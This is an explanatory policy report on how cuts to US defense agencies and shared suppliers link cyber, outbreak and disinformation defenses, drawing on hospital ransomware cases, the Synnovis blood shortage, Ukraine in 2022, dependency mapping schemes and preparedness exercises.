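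A dispute over defenses against information threats has blocked a long renewal of the law, even though cyber defenders want the law and it has support in both parties. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, will support a long renewal only if the bill also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to CISA's past contacts with platforms about posts on COVID-19 and the 2020 election.

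A brief funding lapse closed parts of several departments from 31 January to 3 February 2026. A much longer shutdown, from 14 February to 30 April, affected only DHS because Congress had by then funded the other departments separately. That shutdown included CISA but not the CDC. Separate funding bills can limit how far a shutdown spreads, but they do not fully separate cyber and biological defenses, because DHS also runs the National Biosurveillance Integration Center, which combines outbreak information from many agencies. The White House proposes to move this center into CISA. If Congress agrees, a hiring freeze or political dispute at CISA would affect both cyber defense and outbreak warning.

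### The case for the cuts

The administration gives three main reasons for shrinking these agencies. First, it says in its 2027 budget request that it is removing offices that duplicate effective state and federal programs. Second, it says agencies strayed from their purpose. The request calls CISA's former work on misinformation part of a "censorship industrial complex", and officials say a smaller CISA can concentrate on protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure. Third, it says states and cities can do more for themselves.

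At his Senate hearing on 19 November, Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead CISA, disputed that "more money means more security" and said that spending on the right solutions is what lowers risk, according to MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts*. He is partly right, since several agencies with the same blind spot are not much safer than one, and Congress could reasonably prefer one strong office to four weak ones. But the government closed or cut all four offices dealing with foreign influence without building a stronger one.

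The argument about states is weaker, because the same budget request would cut the main homeland security grant to states from $494 million to $351 million. States also depend on warnings that no single state can produce. Senator Elissa Slotkin told LoSapio that CISA identified a threat to water systems in July 2026 and briefed the states, including Michigan, which she represents. She said the proposed cuts would hit the programs that send such warnings. Her example shows that the smaller CISA could still issue a warning that month, though Daniel says its alerts have become less frequent.

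Some warnings depended on very few people. Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, notes the departure of David Stern, the driving force behind a program that told organizations when ransomware attackers were inside their networks. Because he was one of more than 3,000 employees, the total headcount doesn't show how much his departure could weaken those warnings.

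In its October 2026 strategy, CISA also plans to "deprioritize threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches" and concentrate its staff on the infrastructure whose loss would do the most harm, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026). Ranking assets by consequence makes sense for a smaller agency, but preparations that work for any emergency, such as backup communications and agreed chains of command, are most useful when nobody predicted the cause.

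There is little official evidence so far that the cuts caused particular failures. *The Government Cut People First. Here's What the Record Shows It Cost*, a Banner and Backbone blog post, compared 12 federal lapses since January 2025 with audits, court rulings and investigations. It found official records linking only two of them to lost capacity, at the tax agency and the disaster agency. Auditors had not studied most of the other cuts, so those may also have caused lapses. In August 2026 Democratic lawmakers asked GAO to examine CISA. The November 2026 outages are weak evidence that the cuts did harm, because they began inside companies and other agencies, where a larger CISA would have had few ways to stop them.

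### Britain before the pandemic

The political shock of Brexit weakened Britain's pandemic planning, though nobody had decided to cut it. In 2018 and 2019 the government was preparing to leave the European Union, possibly without a deal. The National Audit Office reported in 2021 that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a Cabinet Office team that coordinated planning for all kinds of emergencies, had assigned 56 of its 94 staff to prepare for a no-deal exit. The government paused or delayed parts of its work on pandemic influenza, and the official Covid-19 inquiry criticized this diversion in 2024.

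Some officials said preparing for Brexit had also helped them, because departments had practiced working in crisis mode and learned more about medical supply chains. The planners' skills carried over to the pandemic, but the pandemic plans they had set aside were still unfinished when COVID-19 arrived.

The British losses were easier to reverse than the American ones because the secretariat's staff still worked there and could return to their old tasks, while the US agencies have to recruit, vet and train replacements. In both countries, though, the work suffered because of decisions about other matters.

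### Twenty teams and two crises

Suppose a country has 20 emergency response teams, and a major cyberattack and a major outbreak would each need 12. The country can handle either crisis alone, but if both happen at once they need 24 teams, and it is four short. Splitting the teams into two specialized groups of ten would not help, because each group would be two teams short even if only one crisis happened.

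If each crisis occupies the teams in 10% of weeks and the two are unrelated, only one is under way in 18% of weeks and both are in 1%, about one week every two years. Teams 21 to 24 would be needed only in that 1%, so they look like waste in almost any budget review.

If the pool loses seven teams, or 35%, its loss is close to CISA's. The remaining 13 teams can still handle either crisis alone, so the cut appears harmless in 99% of weeks. But when both crises happen at once, the shortfall is 11 teams instead of four. Exercises that simulate one crisis at a time would not reveal this larger shortfall.

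The US disaster agency, FEMA, made a similar trade in 2025. Calls to its helpline had returned to normal levels early that year, so it cut the extra staff who help with sudden surges by about half. After floods struck Texas in July, as many as 84% of calls went unanswered between the 6th and the 10th, according to GAO findings that Banner and Backbone quotes. FEMA made the cut itself, without an order from the White House, and the decision was reasonable given the number of calls at the time.

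During COVID-19, governments staffed the response mostly by taking people from other work. In May 2020 the World Health Organization surveyed 155 countries about diseases such as cancer and diabetes. In 94% of those that responded, the health ministry had moved some or all of its staff for these diseases to the pandemic response. This helped the pandemic response but hurt the programs that lost staff, as expected when both draw on the same pool of people.

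Cyber defenders have a similar problem, but it is harder to measure. Many companies pay a security firm in advance for emergency help, and the firm can sell the same experts' time to many clients because those clients seldom need help in the same week. A widespread attack or a faulty update can make many of them need it at once. The outages of November 2026 were an obvious test of this arrangement. TechRadar reports that Americans filed nearly six million outage reports in the seven days to 16 November, more than in any other week of the past year. No one seems to have published how many clients the response firms turned away or kept waiting. Firms could supply that number fairly easily, and it would be better evidence than general complaints about a shortage of experts.

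### Which skills can move between crises?

The 20 teams in the example can work on either crisis, but most specialists cannot. An analyst who traces intruders through a company's network cannot run a virology laboratory, and an epidemiologist who tracks measles would need years of training to analyze malware. A shortage of specialists in one family of defenses therefore rarely reduces staffing in the others directly. This keeps the families more independent, since an outbreak does not occupy malware analysts, but it also means that specialists from other families cannot help when one is overwhelmed.

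The people whom several defenses share tend to have more general jobs. Emergency planners, like those in the British secretariat, can work on almost any crisis. So can press officers, lawyers, contracting staff and managers who know how to run an operations room around the clock. Engineers who run databases and cloud systems are useful to both health and cyber agencies. The US government has been building a shared pool of such engineers, the Tech Force, which hired nearly 500 from private companies in less than a year. Agencies that come to rely on it would compete for the same engineers if two crises happened at once.

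AI specialists probably fall in between. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small group at NIST, tests how useful advanced AI models are to hackers and to people who want to make biological weapons. The testing methods carry over from one subject to the other, but judging whether a model's answer about a virus is correct still takes a biologist. If one model with dangerous cyber abilities and another with dangerous biological abilities came out in the same month, the center would need different subject experts for each but many of the same test engineers.

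General staff are also easier to cut, because each agency can assume that another has some to spare. An estimate of surge capacity should count general staff separately from specialists, and count each person once even if several emergency plans list them.

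## Can crises in different domains make each other worse, and do attackers exploit this?

The example of the 20 response teams assumed that the cyberattack and the outbreak overlapped only by chance. But emergencies can also worsen each other, most simply by competing for the same responders. In October 2020, ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, hit the University of Vermont's hospital network. The same people had to cope with the attack and prepare for a surge of COVID-19 patients.

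A crisis can also cut off the channels that people use to report trouble or hear warnings. In December 2015 intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine and flooded the electricity companies' call centers with calls, which kept customers from reporting the outage.

Loss of trust is the slowest way one crisis worsens another. During the Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo, Patrick Vinck and colleagues surveyed 961 adults in September 2018. About a third trusted local authorities to represent their interests, and a quarter believed the outbreak was not real. People with little trust were much less willing to accept a vaccine or go to a clinic. The survey cannot prove that distrust caused the reluctance, but it suggests how a deception campaign could weaken the response to an outbreak.

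One crisis can also reduce the capacity needed to respond to another. A hospital with 100 beds and 80 patients can handle 15 more patients during an outbreak, or the loss of 15 beds to a cyberattack, but if both happen at once it has 95 patients for 85 beds.

### Ransomware during COVID-19

In March 2020 ransomware hit Brno University Hospital, one of the Czech Republic's main COVID-19 testing centers. The hospital shut down all its computers and postponed operations, according to *Health Care Cybersecurity Challenges and Solutions Under the Climate of COVID-19*. A Vermont hospital sent some critical patients elsewhere after a cyberattack, Fortune (2020) reports. Its main laboratory, which ran about 8,000 tests a day, printed or hand-wrote the results and had staff carry them to specialists. Stephen Leffler, the hospital's president, told Congress in 2023 that the attack had been much harder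 than the pandemic.

CISA used the Vermont attack to study what happens when two shocks coincide. *Provide Medical Care is in Critical Condition* (CISA, 2021) measures strain by the share of intensive-care beds in use, which predicted later excess deaths (deaths above the expected number). A related CDC paper estimated about 12,000 excess deaths nationwide in the two weeks after intensive-care use reached 75%, and about 80,000 after it reached 100%. By these estimates, a one-third rise in intensive-care use goes with more than six times as many deaths, so even a small loss of capacity is dangerous when hospitals are nearly full.

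Vermont hospitals hit by a cyberattack reached a dangerous level of strain earlier than other hospitals and stayed there longer, according to SC Media's *CISA*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Early CISA findings suggest link between ransomware and patient mortality* adds that the region's other hospitals were too busy to take patients from the attacked ones.

This is reasonable evidence that the attack did harm during the pandemic, but not that the pandemic made the attack worse. Showing that would require comparing it with attacks in ordinary years. Josh Corman, a senior adviser at CISA, said the findings might hold without COVID-19, and CISA called its analysis preliminary.

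The best evidence on the size of the harm comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, which links a database of hospital attacks to claims from Medicare, the US insurance program mainly for people over 65. The published version, as reported in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), found that patient numbers fell by 17 to 24% in the first week. Deaths rose by 34 to 38% among patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began. If 3 in 100 such patients would normally die, about 4 in 100 die during an attack. These are averages over all the attacks, so they don't show whether the ones during the pandemic were deadlier.

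A cyberattack on one hospital can also disrupt care at others nearby. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* examined two emergency departments in San Diego while a neighboring hospital group was under attack in 2021. Ambulance arrivals rose by 35% and the median wait by 48%. Another study, cited in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, found that the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived with good brain function at neighboring hospitals fell from 40% to 4.5%. That study had few patients (one survivor out of 22 would give 4.5%), so the true drop could be much smaller.

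Ireland was luckier when ransomware locked about 80% of its health service's computer systems in May 2021, because the COVID-19 vaccination system ran separately in the cloud and kept working. The consulting firm PwC, which reviewed the attack for the health service, said the harm could have been considerably greater if the attackers had locked the cloud systems too.

### The Synnovis attack and the blood supply

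On 3 June 2024 a ransomware group attacked Synnovis, a company that runs laboratory tests for several London hospitals. Britain's National Health Service initially counted more than 800 delayed operations (American Hospital Association [AHA], 2024), and the final total was about 1,700. In 2025 one of the hospital trusts said that a long wait for a blood test result during the attack had contributed to a patient's death.

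The hospitals could no longer quickly match donated blood to patients, so they gave type O, the safest choice when a patient's type is unknown. Only 8% of people have O-negative blood, but it already made up 15% of the blood that hospitals used, according to The Record. NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack* says that the extra use of type O contributed to a national shortage. An attack on one company in London had therefore helped deplete a stock that hospitals across England shared.

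The attack and unfilled appointments at donor centers both contributed to the shortage, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *NHS calls national blood shortage amber alert* (2024). When the service issued the alert on 25 July, it had enough O-negative blood for 1.6 days.

A rough calculation suggests that a small gap between blood use and donation can cause a shortage. If the stock stood at the service's usual target of six days on 3 June, it lost 4.4 days' supply in 52 days, so donors were replacing about 8% less than hospitals used. The alert asked hospitals to save type O for essential cases. NHS Blood and Transplant later reported that demand for type O had fallen by 5%, which would close more than half of such a gap, and that donor centers had added 1,000 appointments a week.

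The cyberattack on Synnovis caused a blood shortage, but there is no sign that the attackers planned the shortage. They seem to have wanted a ransom. Later that summer, after a ransomware attack on a blood supplier in Florida, the state's hospital association recommended that hospitals prepare for a critical shortage. If a major accident or outbreak had followed either attack, hospitals would have started with less blood than usual.

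### Ukraine in February 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the best-documented case of an attacker deliberately combining different methods. On 15 February 2022 a flood of traffic disrupted the websites of Ukraine's defense ministry and two large banks. Ukrainians also received text messages falsely claiming that cash machines had stopped working. The US and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence for the website attack. Nobody has publicly proved who sent the messages. Together, the attack and the messages could have started a run on the banks, but the banks recovered quickly.

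On 23 February 2022, malware that erases data appeared on hundreds of Ukrainian computers. The next morning, about an hour before Russia invaded, an attack disabled satellite modems on a network owned by Viasat, an American company whose customers included the Ukrainian military. It also cut off tens of thousands of users elsewhere in Europe, and a German manufacturer lost remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines. The European Union, Britain and the United States attributed the satellite attack to Russia.

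Within days, Russian officials falsely claimed that President Zelensky had fled Kyiv, and he responded by filming himself in the city's streets. In March hackers used a cyberattack on a Ukrainian broadcaster's website to spread a fake video of him telling soldiers to surrender. That month Russian officials also began accusing the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The UN's disarmament chief said she knew of no such program.

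The combination did less harm than its timing might suggest. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, at first described a huge loss of communications, but later explained that the satellite link was the army's backup and that its main lines had kept working. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, concluded in December 2022 that Russia's cyber operations had added little to its military campaign, although he considered the Viasat attack one of the more significant operations.

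### Rumors without an attack in November 2026

In November 2026 people reacted to outages as if an attack had caused them, although no evidence of one has become public. The likely causes were bugs, botched maintenance and perhaps hurried patching. Rumors of a blackout had started earlier. On 30 September the Pentagon set up FORTRESS America, a program to keep the military supplied during disruptions, and social media users misread it as a plan for a 90-day blackout. From late October, posts linked the supposed blackout to 17 November, the date of a one-minute test of the national alert system on radio and television. Albeu's *How fears of a global blackout on November 17 took hold* describes a doctored video of President Trump announcing the blackout, and accounts that promoted cryptocurrencies by urging people to take their savings out of banks.

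The outages then seemed to confirm the story. FEMA's test of a public warning channel itself caused alarm, and the agency had to declare that the test concealed "no secret emergency", according to Hindustan Times' *JD Vance says ‘we don’t see a crisis coming down’*. IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* checked a viral list of 13 outages and found that four were based only on user reports. Two of the banks on the list said their systems were running normally.

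*Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) cites an estimate by the monitoring firm PeakMetrics that bots, or automated accounts, wrote about 30% of the posts promoting conspiracy theories. That share alone doesn't show a coordinated campaign, because bots are also common in ordinary discussion. During Workday's outage, they wrote 34% of the conspiracy posts and 27% of the others. The gap is only seven percentage points, and the firm identified both bots and conspiracy posts automatically, so classification errors could affect it. The firm saw a few foreign state-aligned accounts but could not say who ran most of the bots.

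Silence may have mattered more. On the second day of the Microsoft outage, speculative posts nearly tripled, and almost one post in five offered an alternative explanation. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* reports that some experts found the official explanation plausible but lacked the evidence to confirm it.

Shoppers had begun stocking up on supplies such as generators, water and canned food before the outages. CBS News' *Consumers stock their doomsday pantries as tech outages cause jitters* reports that sales of water purification tablets in the four weeks to 1 November, before any of the outages, were 154% higher than a year earlier. Antena 3's *Economia Apocalipsei". Teama de atacurile cibernetice a scumpit kiturile de supraviețuire* cites card data showing that spending at emergency-supply brands from 12 to 17 November was about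 400% higher than a year earlier. The outages probably caused some of that increase, but separating their effect from that of the rumor would require figures for the days in between. An analyst told CBS News that the purchases were too small to matter to Walmart's total sales.

### Why an attacker differs from a random failure

Marcus Rogers of Purdue University asked in the Los Angeles Times how much easier a targeted attack would be if small errors can bring such systems down. Failure rates don't measure this, because a worn bearing breaks at a moment unrelated to anything else at the plant, while an attacker can choose the moment and the target.

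Suppose that a country's defenses use 20 suppliers, that only one of them supports all three families of defense, and that an outbreak is under way in 10% of weeks. If a supplier fails at random, the chance that it is the shared one and that an outbreak is under way is

1/20 × 1/10 = 1/200.

An attacker who could disable any supplier, knew which one was shared and could wait for an outbreak would produce the worst case every time. Real attackers know less, but one who picked the right supplier half the time and the right moment half the time would produce the worst case one time in four, 50 times as often as would happen by chance.

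Albert, Jeong and Barabási showed in *Nature* in 2000 that targeted attacks can damage a network more than random failures do. In simulated networks where a few nodes have very many connections, removing a random 5% of nodes barely affected communication among the rest, while removing the most connected 5% doubled the average distance between nodes. John Doyle and colleagues objected in 2005 that the real internet is sturdier than this model. Its most connected routers tend to sit at the edges, where they serve many customers, so losing one does not split the core.

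Networks that depend on each other are harder to protect. In 2011, Xuqing Huang and colleagues modeled pairs of networks in which a node fails if its partner in the other network fails. Protecting the most connected nodes works well in a single network, but it helped much less in these pairs, because a well-connected node can still fail when a poorly connected partner does.

Gerald Brown and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School modeled attacks on real infrastructure, including power grids, as a contest. The defender strengthens some components, the attacker picks the most damaging targets that remain, and the defender then runs the damaged system as well as possible. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (2006) concluded that defenders should protect the components that matter most, which are often not the ones that fail most frequently.

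The probability of an attack also depends on what defenders do. Suppose that disabling the shared supplier stops three defenses, disabling any other supplier stops one, and attacks succeed 40% of the time. An attacker can then expect to stop 1.2 defenses by attacking the shared supplier and 0.4 by attacking another. If defenders strengthen the shared supplier until attacks on it succeed only 10% of the time, the expected number falls to 0.3, so the attacker attacks another supplier instead. The probability of an attack on the shared supplier falls from near certainty to near zero, and neither value could have been predicted from past failures. In 2008, the US National Research Council criticized a federal assessment of bioterrorism risk for assigning fixed probabilities to attackers' choices, and recommended treating attackers as intelligent opponents who adapt.

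These models describe a capable attacker who wants to cause as much harm as possible. Few attackers fit that description, so the models probably overstate the danger from most of them. An intruder who waits for an outbreak may be discovered before one occurs, and a criminal who wants a ransom gains little from a national emergency that brings in the intelligence services. Large shared suppliers also tend to have better security.

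### Deliberate combination or opportunism?

When an attack happens during another crisis, the timing is weak evidence that the attacker planned the overlap. Every attack on a hospital in 2021 coincided with the pandemic, but attacks on US health organizations were already rising before it. CISA's *Cybersecurity Perspectives* (2021) says that attackers looked for health organizations that could not tolerate downtime and might be short of staff because of COVID-19. Such opportunism can harm patients as much as a planned overlap, but it does not require the attacker to create the second crisis. Microsoft said in April 2020 that fewer than 2% of the threats it tracked each day used the pandemic as bait, and that attackers were mostly reusing existing tools with pandemic themes.

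The strongest evidence that attackers deliberately combine threats is for cyberattacks and deception, as in Ukraine. Governments have also used deception to exploit outbreaks they did not cause. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had secretly used fake accounts in 2020 and 2021 to discredit China's COVID-19 vaccine in the Philippines. Nobody has measured how many people refused a vaccine as a result.

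There is much less evidence of attackers combining a cyberattack with an outbreak. The most suggestive case is the weekend of 14 and 15 March 2020, when a flood of traffic hit the US health department's website while false text messages announced a national quarantine. The health secretary said the department's networks had kept working normally, and there is no public evidence that one group was behind both. There also seems to be no public record of an attacker releasing a pathogen and supporting the release with a cyberattack or a deception campaign.

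One reason may be that few groups have all the necessary skills. AI could loosen that limit, though probably more slowly for biology than for cyberattacks and deception. The Los Angeles Times reports an FBI warning that criminals and state-aligned hackers had used the same AI-driven platform since at least August 2026 against sectors including government, health care and telecommunications. The FBI described separate campaigns by various groups, not one group attacking several sectors to compound the harm.

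## How can shared dependencies be found before a crisis?

Defenders can find shared dependencies, such as common suppliers, by mapping what each defense relies on or by running exercises in which those supports fail. Mapping is cheaper and can cover far more suppliers. But a map is based on what people believe about their systems, and an exercise can show that those beliefs are wrong.

### The US list of National Critical Functions

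The United States began with a national database of critical sites, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked states to nominate after the attacks of September 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one item, while New York City entered its subway stations separately. A shorter list, limited to sites whose loss would cause a regional or national catastrophe, had 1,404 entries in May 2021.

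Even a careful list of critical sites can miss a weakness they share. In GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), officials from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, give the example of a large transformer on the electric grid. Losing one might not do enough damage to put it on the list. But an attacker could disable many transformers together if they had the same flaw, and the process for choosing sites did not account for that. Ranking a plant's pumps by the harm from losing each one alone would miss common-cause failures in the same way.

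So CISA began to analyze functions as well as sites. In April 2019 it published 55 National Critical Functions, activities of government and business whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. According to CISA's *National Critical Functions*, officials drew up the list with companies and agencies from all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Nine functions connect people and systems, nine distribute goods and utilities, 24 manage activities and risks such as emergencies and hazardous materials, and 13 supply goods and services such as water. The list includes managing cyber incidents, supporting community health and providing identity services, such as login systems. No function covers detecting or correcting false information, so the list covers information defenses less well than cyber or biological ones.

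To find what a function depends on, analysts break it into sub-functions, then identify the systems that carry those out, and finally the physical assets and technologies involved. For example, "Supply water" leads to public water systems and then to treatment plants. Kolasky (2021), in *Status Update on the National Critical Functions*, reported that his center at CISA had divided the 55 functions into 294 primary sub-functions and 1,059 secondary ones, and had identified 3,319 sub-functions across all levels.

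Analysts link functions to suppliers by asking how widely the functions rely on one product. If many gas compressor stations use pumps from a single manufacturer, a fault in that pump threatens all of them. Some operating systems help deliver most of the 55 functions. Kolasky also describes a risk register that put cyberattacks, pandemics and false information side by side, one of the few official tools to cover all three kinds of threat. Weinstock's *Generation and Application of NCF Data Network Layers for Risk Analysis* describes work at Sandia National Laboratories to turn the sub-functions into network layers. Analysts could presumably use these to follow a failure from one function to the next.

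CISA applied the method in May 2021, when a cyberattack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States. Its analysts projected that storage tanks on the Gulf Coast would fill, which would slow the refineries there, while the East Coast used up fuel reserves it might need for other emergencies.

GAO interviewed 25 officials and industry representatives about the framework, and only seven knew of it and supported it. Most did not understand its goals or where their organizations fit. In one region, CISA's own advisers said all 55 functions seemed equally critical, so they could not tell what to protect first. CISA replied that it had designed the functions for national analysis and that people with local duties were the least likely to know them. That is a reasonable defense of the list, but mapping suppliers requires data from the companies that buy from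 them, and industry officials in one sector said CISA's requests for data were often broad or had unclear goals.

GAO also found that CISA had no documented plan for the framework, and according to GAO's latest update, this was still true in July 2025. By then the future of the list was in doubt, because the White House's March 2025 executive order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, had included the functions among several "overlapping and overbroad" schemes and required DHS to propose changes. The order also created a National Risk Register, meant to quantify the risks to infrastructure and guide federal spending. The register was apparently still in development nineteen months after the order, when MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reported that CISA planned to help the White House produce it.

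CISA does not seem to have announced an end to the functions, but it may have fewer people and less data for them. For 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut 35 positions and $70 million from the center that runs the list (Federal News Network, *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions*, 2025). For 2027, it proposed cutting $18.5 million, most of the budget, from a unit that develops software for analyzing risks across sectors (Cybersecurity Dive). In September, CISA also withdrew its Cyber Resilience Reviews, in which advisers interviewed an organization about its ability to keep working through an attack (Alger, *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*, 2026). It had carried out 112 of these reviews in the 2020 fiscal year.

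In March 2025 DHS also ended the arrangement under which companies had discussed infrastructure risks confidentially with officials since 2006. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, did not appear until the summer of 2026 and has an initial term of two years, according to Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*.

### European and British rules on critical suppliers

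European financial regulators look for shared dependencies in firms' contracts. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of every contract with a technology supplier. For services that support their most important work, firms must also name the subcontractors those services depend on. National authorities collect the registers and pass them to the EU's financial supervisors, who can then see how many firms use the same company.

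In November 2025 the supervisors used these registers to designate 19 suppliers as critical. They considered how many important firms relied on each supplier, how far the effects of its failure would spread, and how hard it would be to replace. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the data center operator Equinix, telecommunications companies such as Orange and Deutsche Telekom, and the data provider Bloomberg. It does not include OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models some of the listed cloud companies sell. Supervisors can inspect the designated suppliers and fine those that refuse to cooperate.

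The British rules, also from January 2025, make suppliers do part of the mapping. Once the Treasury designates a company as a critical third party to the financial sector, the company has 12 months to document the people, technology and outside suppliers behind its most important services. This makes sense because a cloud provider knows its subcontractors far better than its customers do. But the requirement applies only to designated companies, and in January 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any.

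Both sets of rules cover finance, which is not among the three families of defense. Many of the 19 suppliers almost certainly also serve hospitals, laboratories and newsrooms, but the registers do not show which ones. A broader EU directive, on critical entities, required governments to identify, by July 2026, the organizations that provide essential services in 11 sectors, including health, energy and digital infrastructure. Those organizations must assess how far they depend on other sectors. A bill the British government introduced in November 2025 would let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services, which could include laboratory companies like Synnovis. Fact-checkers and most newsrooms fall outside all of these rules.

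The European rules are probably better than the American list of functions at finding shared suppliers, because they legally require firms to report their suppliers' names. The American list is much broader, and is the only one of these schemes that considers outbreaks and false information together with cyberattacks. No country seems to collect supplier names across all three families of defense.

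### Tracing six defenses to their suppliers' suppliers

The basic procedure is simple enough to do in a spreadsheet. The organization that runs each defense lists the suppliers that the defense could not work without. Those suppliers then list their own essential suppliers, who form the second tier. An analyst looks for names that appear more than once and counts how many defenses, and how many families of defense, depend on each.

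The example below is invented. In the last three columns are the second-tier services on which each direct supplier relies.

| Defense | Direct supplier | AI model | Hosting | Staff login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion monitoring (cyber) | Company A | Model 1 | Cloud X | Login P |
| Patch testing (cyber) | Company B | Model 2 | Cloud Y | Login Q |
| DNA-order screening (biological) | Company C | None | Own servers | Login P |
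| Outbreak reporting (biological) | Company D | Model 1 | Cloud X | Login Q |
| Fake-video detection (information) | Company E | Model 2 | Cloud Y | Login P |
| Public alerts (information) | Company F | None | Cloud Y | Login R |

The six defenses have six different direct suppliers, so a review of only those suppliers would find nothing in common. At the second tier, almost every supplier is shared. Each model and each cloud platform supports two families of defense, and Login P supports all three. Login P would be easy to miss because people rarely think of a login service as part of a defense against pathogens. The DNA-screening company looks like the most independent of the six because it runs its own servers and uses no AI, but its staff cannot start work if Login P is down.

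Tracing dependencies one tier further can change the result again. Suppose that Login P runs on Cloud X. An outage at Cloud X then stops intrusion monitoring and outbreak reporting directly, and it stops DNA screening and fake-video detection because their staff cannot log in. Cloud X can therefore disable four of the six defenses, not just the two that run on it directly, and affect every family.

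Besides the count, the analyst should record how long each defense can manage without each item, since some can last much longer than others. Estimating probabilities from the map would also require data on how often each item fails.

### The limits of mapping

Suppliers often cannot or will not answer questions about shared dependencies. Contracts require cloud providers to protect their customers' information, and Pendleton and colleagues explain that a provider may know little about customers who only rent computing power, beyond their bills and patterns of traffic. The provider may therefore be unable to tell whether a customer is running an outbreak database or an online shop. In a 2023 report, the US Treasury found that many financial institutions, though among the most closely regulated companies, struggled to get information from their cloud providers about software dependencies and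 past incidents.

The work also grows quickly with each tier. If each of the six direct suppliers in the example has ten suppliers, and each of those has ten more, the analyst has 60 companies to question at the second tier and 600 at the third. Many would be foreign and have no duty to reply. One practical way to limit the work is to trace only the items whose loss would weaken a defense within a day or two.

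A dependency map goes out of date. If 3% of the links change each month, about 69% (0.97¹²) will still be correct after a year. Links to AI models may change faster, because a company can switch models by editing one line in a settings file. Some gateways choose a model separately for each request, so the map has to record every model the gateway might use. The EU's financial registers are filed annually, which is reasonable for tracking data centers but rather slow for tracking models.

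A map would also help attackers, who could use it to find the shared supplier among the 20 in the earlier example. The US government keeps its list of the most critical sites classified, and in 2025 it also closed a public collection of infrastructure data that researchers and communities had used for emergency planning. But secrecy also hurts defenders, because a hospital cannot avoid a shared supplier it doesn't know about. As a reasonable compromise, the EU's supervisors publish the names of the critical suppliers but not which bank uses which supplier for what.

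Some dependencies are missing from every map because nobody knows about them. Before the AWS outage of October 2025, for example, few AWS customers outside the United States would have listed a login check in Virginia among their data service's dependencies.

### Exercises for one kind of threat

Exercises can, in principle, find shared dependencies. In a tabletop exercise, officials meet to talk through their decisions as organizers present a scenario. In a functional exercise, staff work from their usual places and use their real communication channels, but nobody sends out trucks or vaccines. The best-known exercises have each focused on one kind of threat.

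| Exercise | Scenario | Main lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Clade X, 2018 | Terrorists release an engineered virus that kills 150 million people | The United States needs to be able to develop vaccines and drugs within months |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | An influenza pandemic from China kills 586,000 Americans | Agencies did not know who was in charge, and the country could not make enough protective equipment and medicines |
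| GridEx V, 2019 | Cyber and physical attacks on the North American grid | Electricity companies should coordinate more closely with gas and communications companies |
| Cyber Storm 2020 | Attacks on the internet's address, routing and certificate systems | Organizations needed to know more about old weaknesses in these shared systems |

These exercises varied widely in size. In Clade X, a one-day tabletop exercise run by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Washington, a handful of former officials and other experts played the president's advisers. The US health department ran Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019 with 12 states and dozens of hospitals. GridEx, which NERC organizes every two years, drew more than 7,000 people in 2019 and about 15,000 in 2023.

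The 2020 edition of Cyber Storm, CISA's national cyber exercise, is the most relevant to common-cause failure because its scenario attacked services that every organization on the internet shares. It was held that August, with about 2,000 participants working remotely because of COVID-19. As a result, the exercise also tested, by accident, how people respond to an attack when they rely on home internet connections and video calls, which no earlier edition had done.

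The largest recent exercise was Britain's Pegasus, which simulated a pandemic of a new enterovirus, from a family of viruses that includes polio. Ministers and officials from every government department, the devolved governments and local emergency planners took part on three days between September and November 2025. These covered the virus's emergence, attempts to contain it and the response once it was widespread. The government planned a further phase on recovery for 2026. Officials called Pegasus the biggest pandemic exercise in the country's history and promised to publish what they learned.

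Exercises of this type mainly find dependencies within their own subject. Crimson Contagion showed that hospitals and health agencies would compete for the same imported masks and needles. But the organizers of an exercise about a virus have little reason to check whether the health agency and cyber defenders use the same data platform, and they usually assume that phones, power and software keep working so that players can concentrate on the disease.

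### Exercises that combined threats

The closest thing to a cross-domain exercise is TOPOFF 2, a US exercise held in May 2003. It simulated a radiological bomb in Seattle and a release of pneumonic plague in Chicago during the same week, along with a cyberattack. More than 8,000 people took part, including staff at 64 Illinois hospitals. The official summary found that hospitals and health departments were sending much of their data by telephone and fax, and that the volume of calls overwhelmed them. The exercise exposed this shared dependency because so many organizations needed the same lines at once.

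Cyber Europe 2022, an exercise the EU's cybersecurity agency ran for more than 800 participants, simulated a cyberattack combined with deception in healthcare. On the first day, manipulated laboratory results circulated while hackers attacked hospital networks. On the second, attackers threatened to release patients' records, and a campaign claimed that a medical implant was unsafe. The scenario did not include an outbreak, so the hospitals were not already full.

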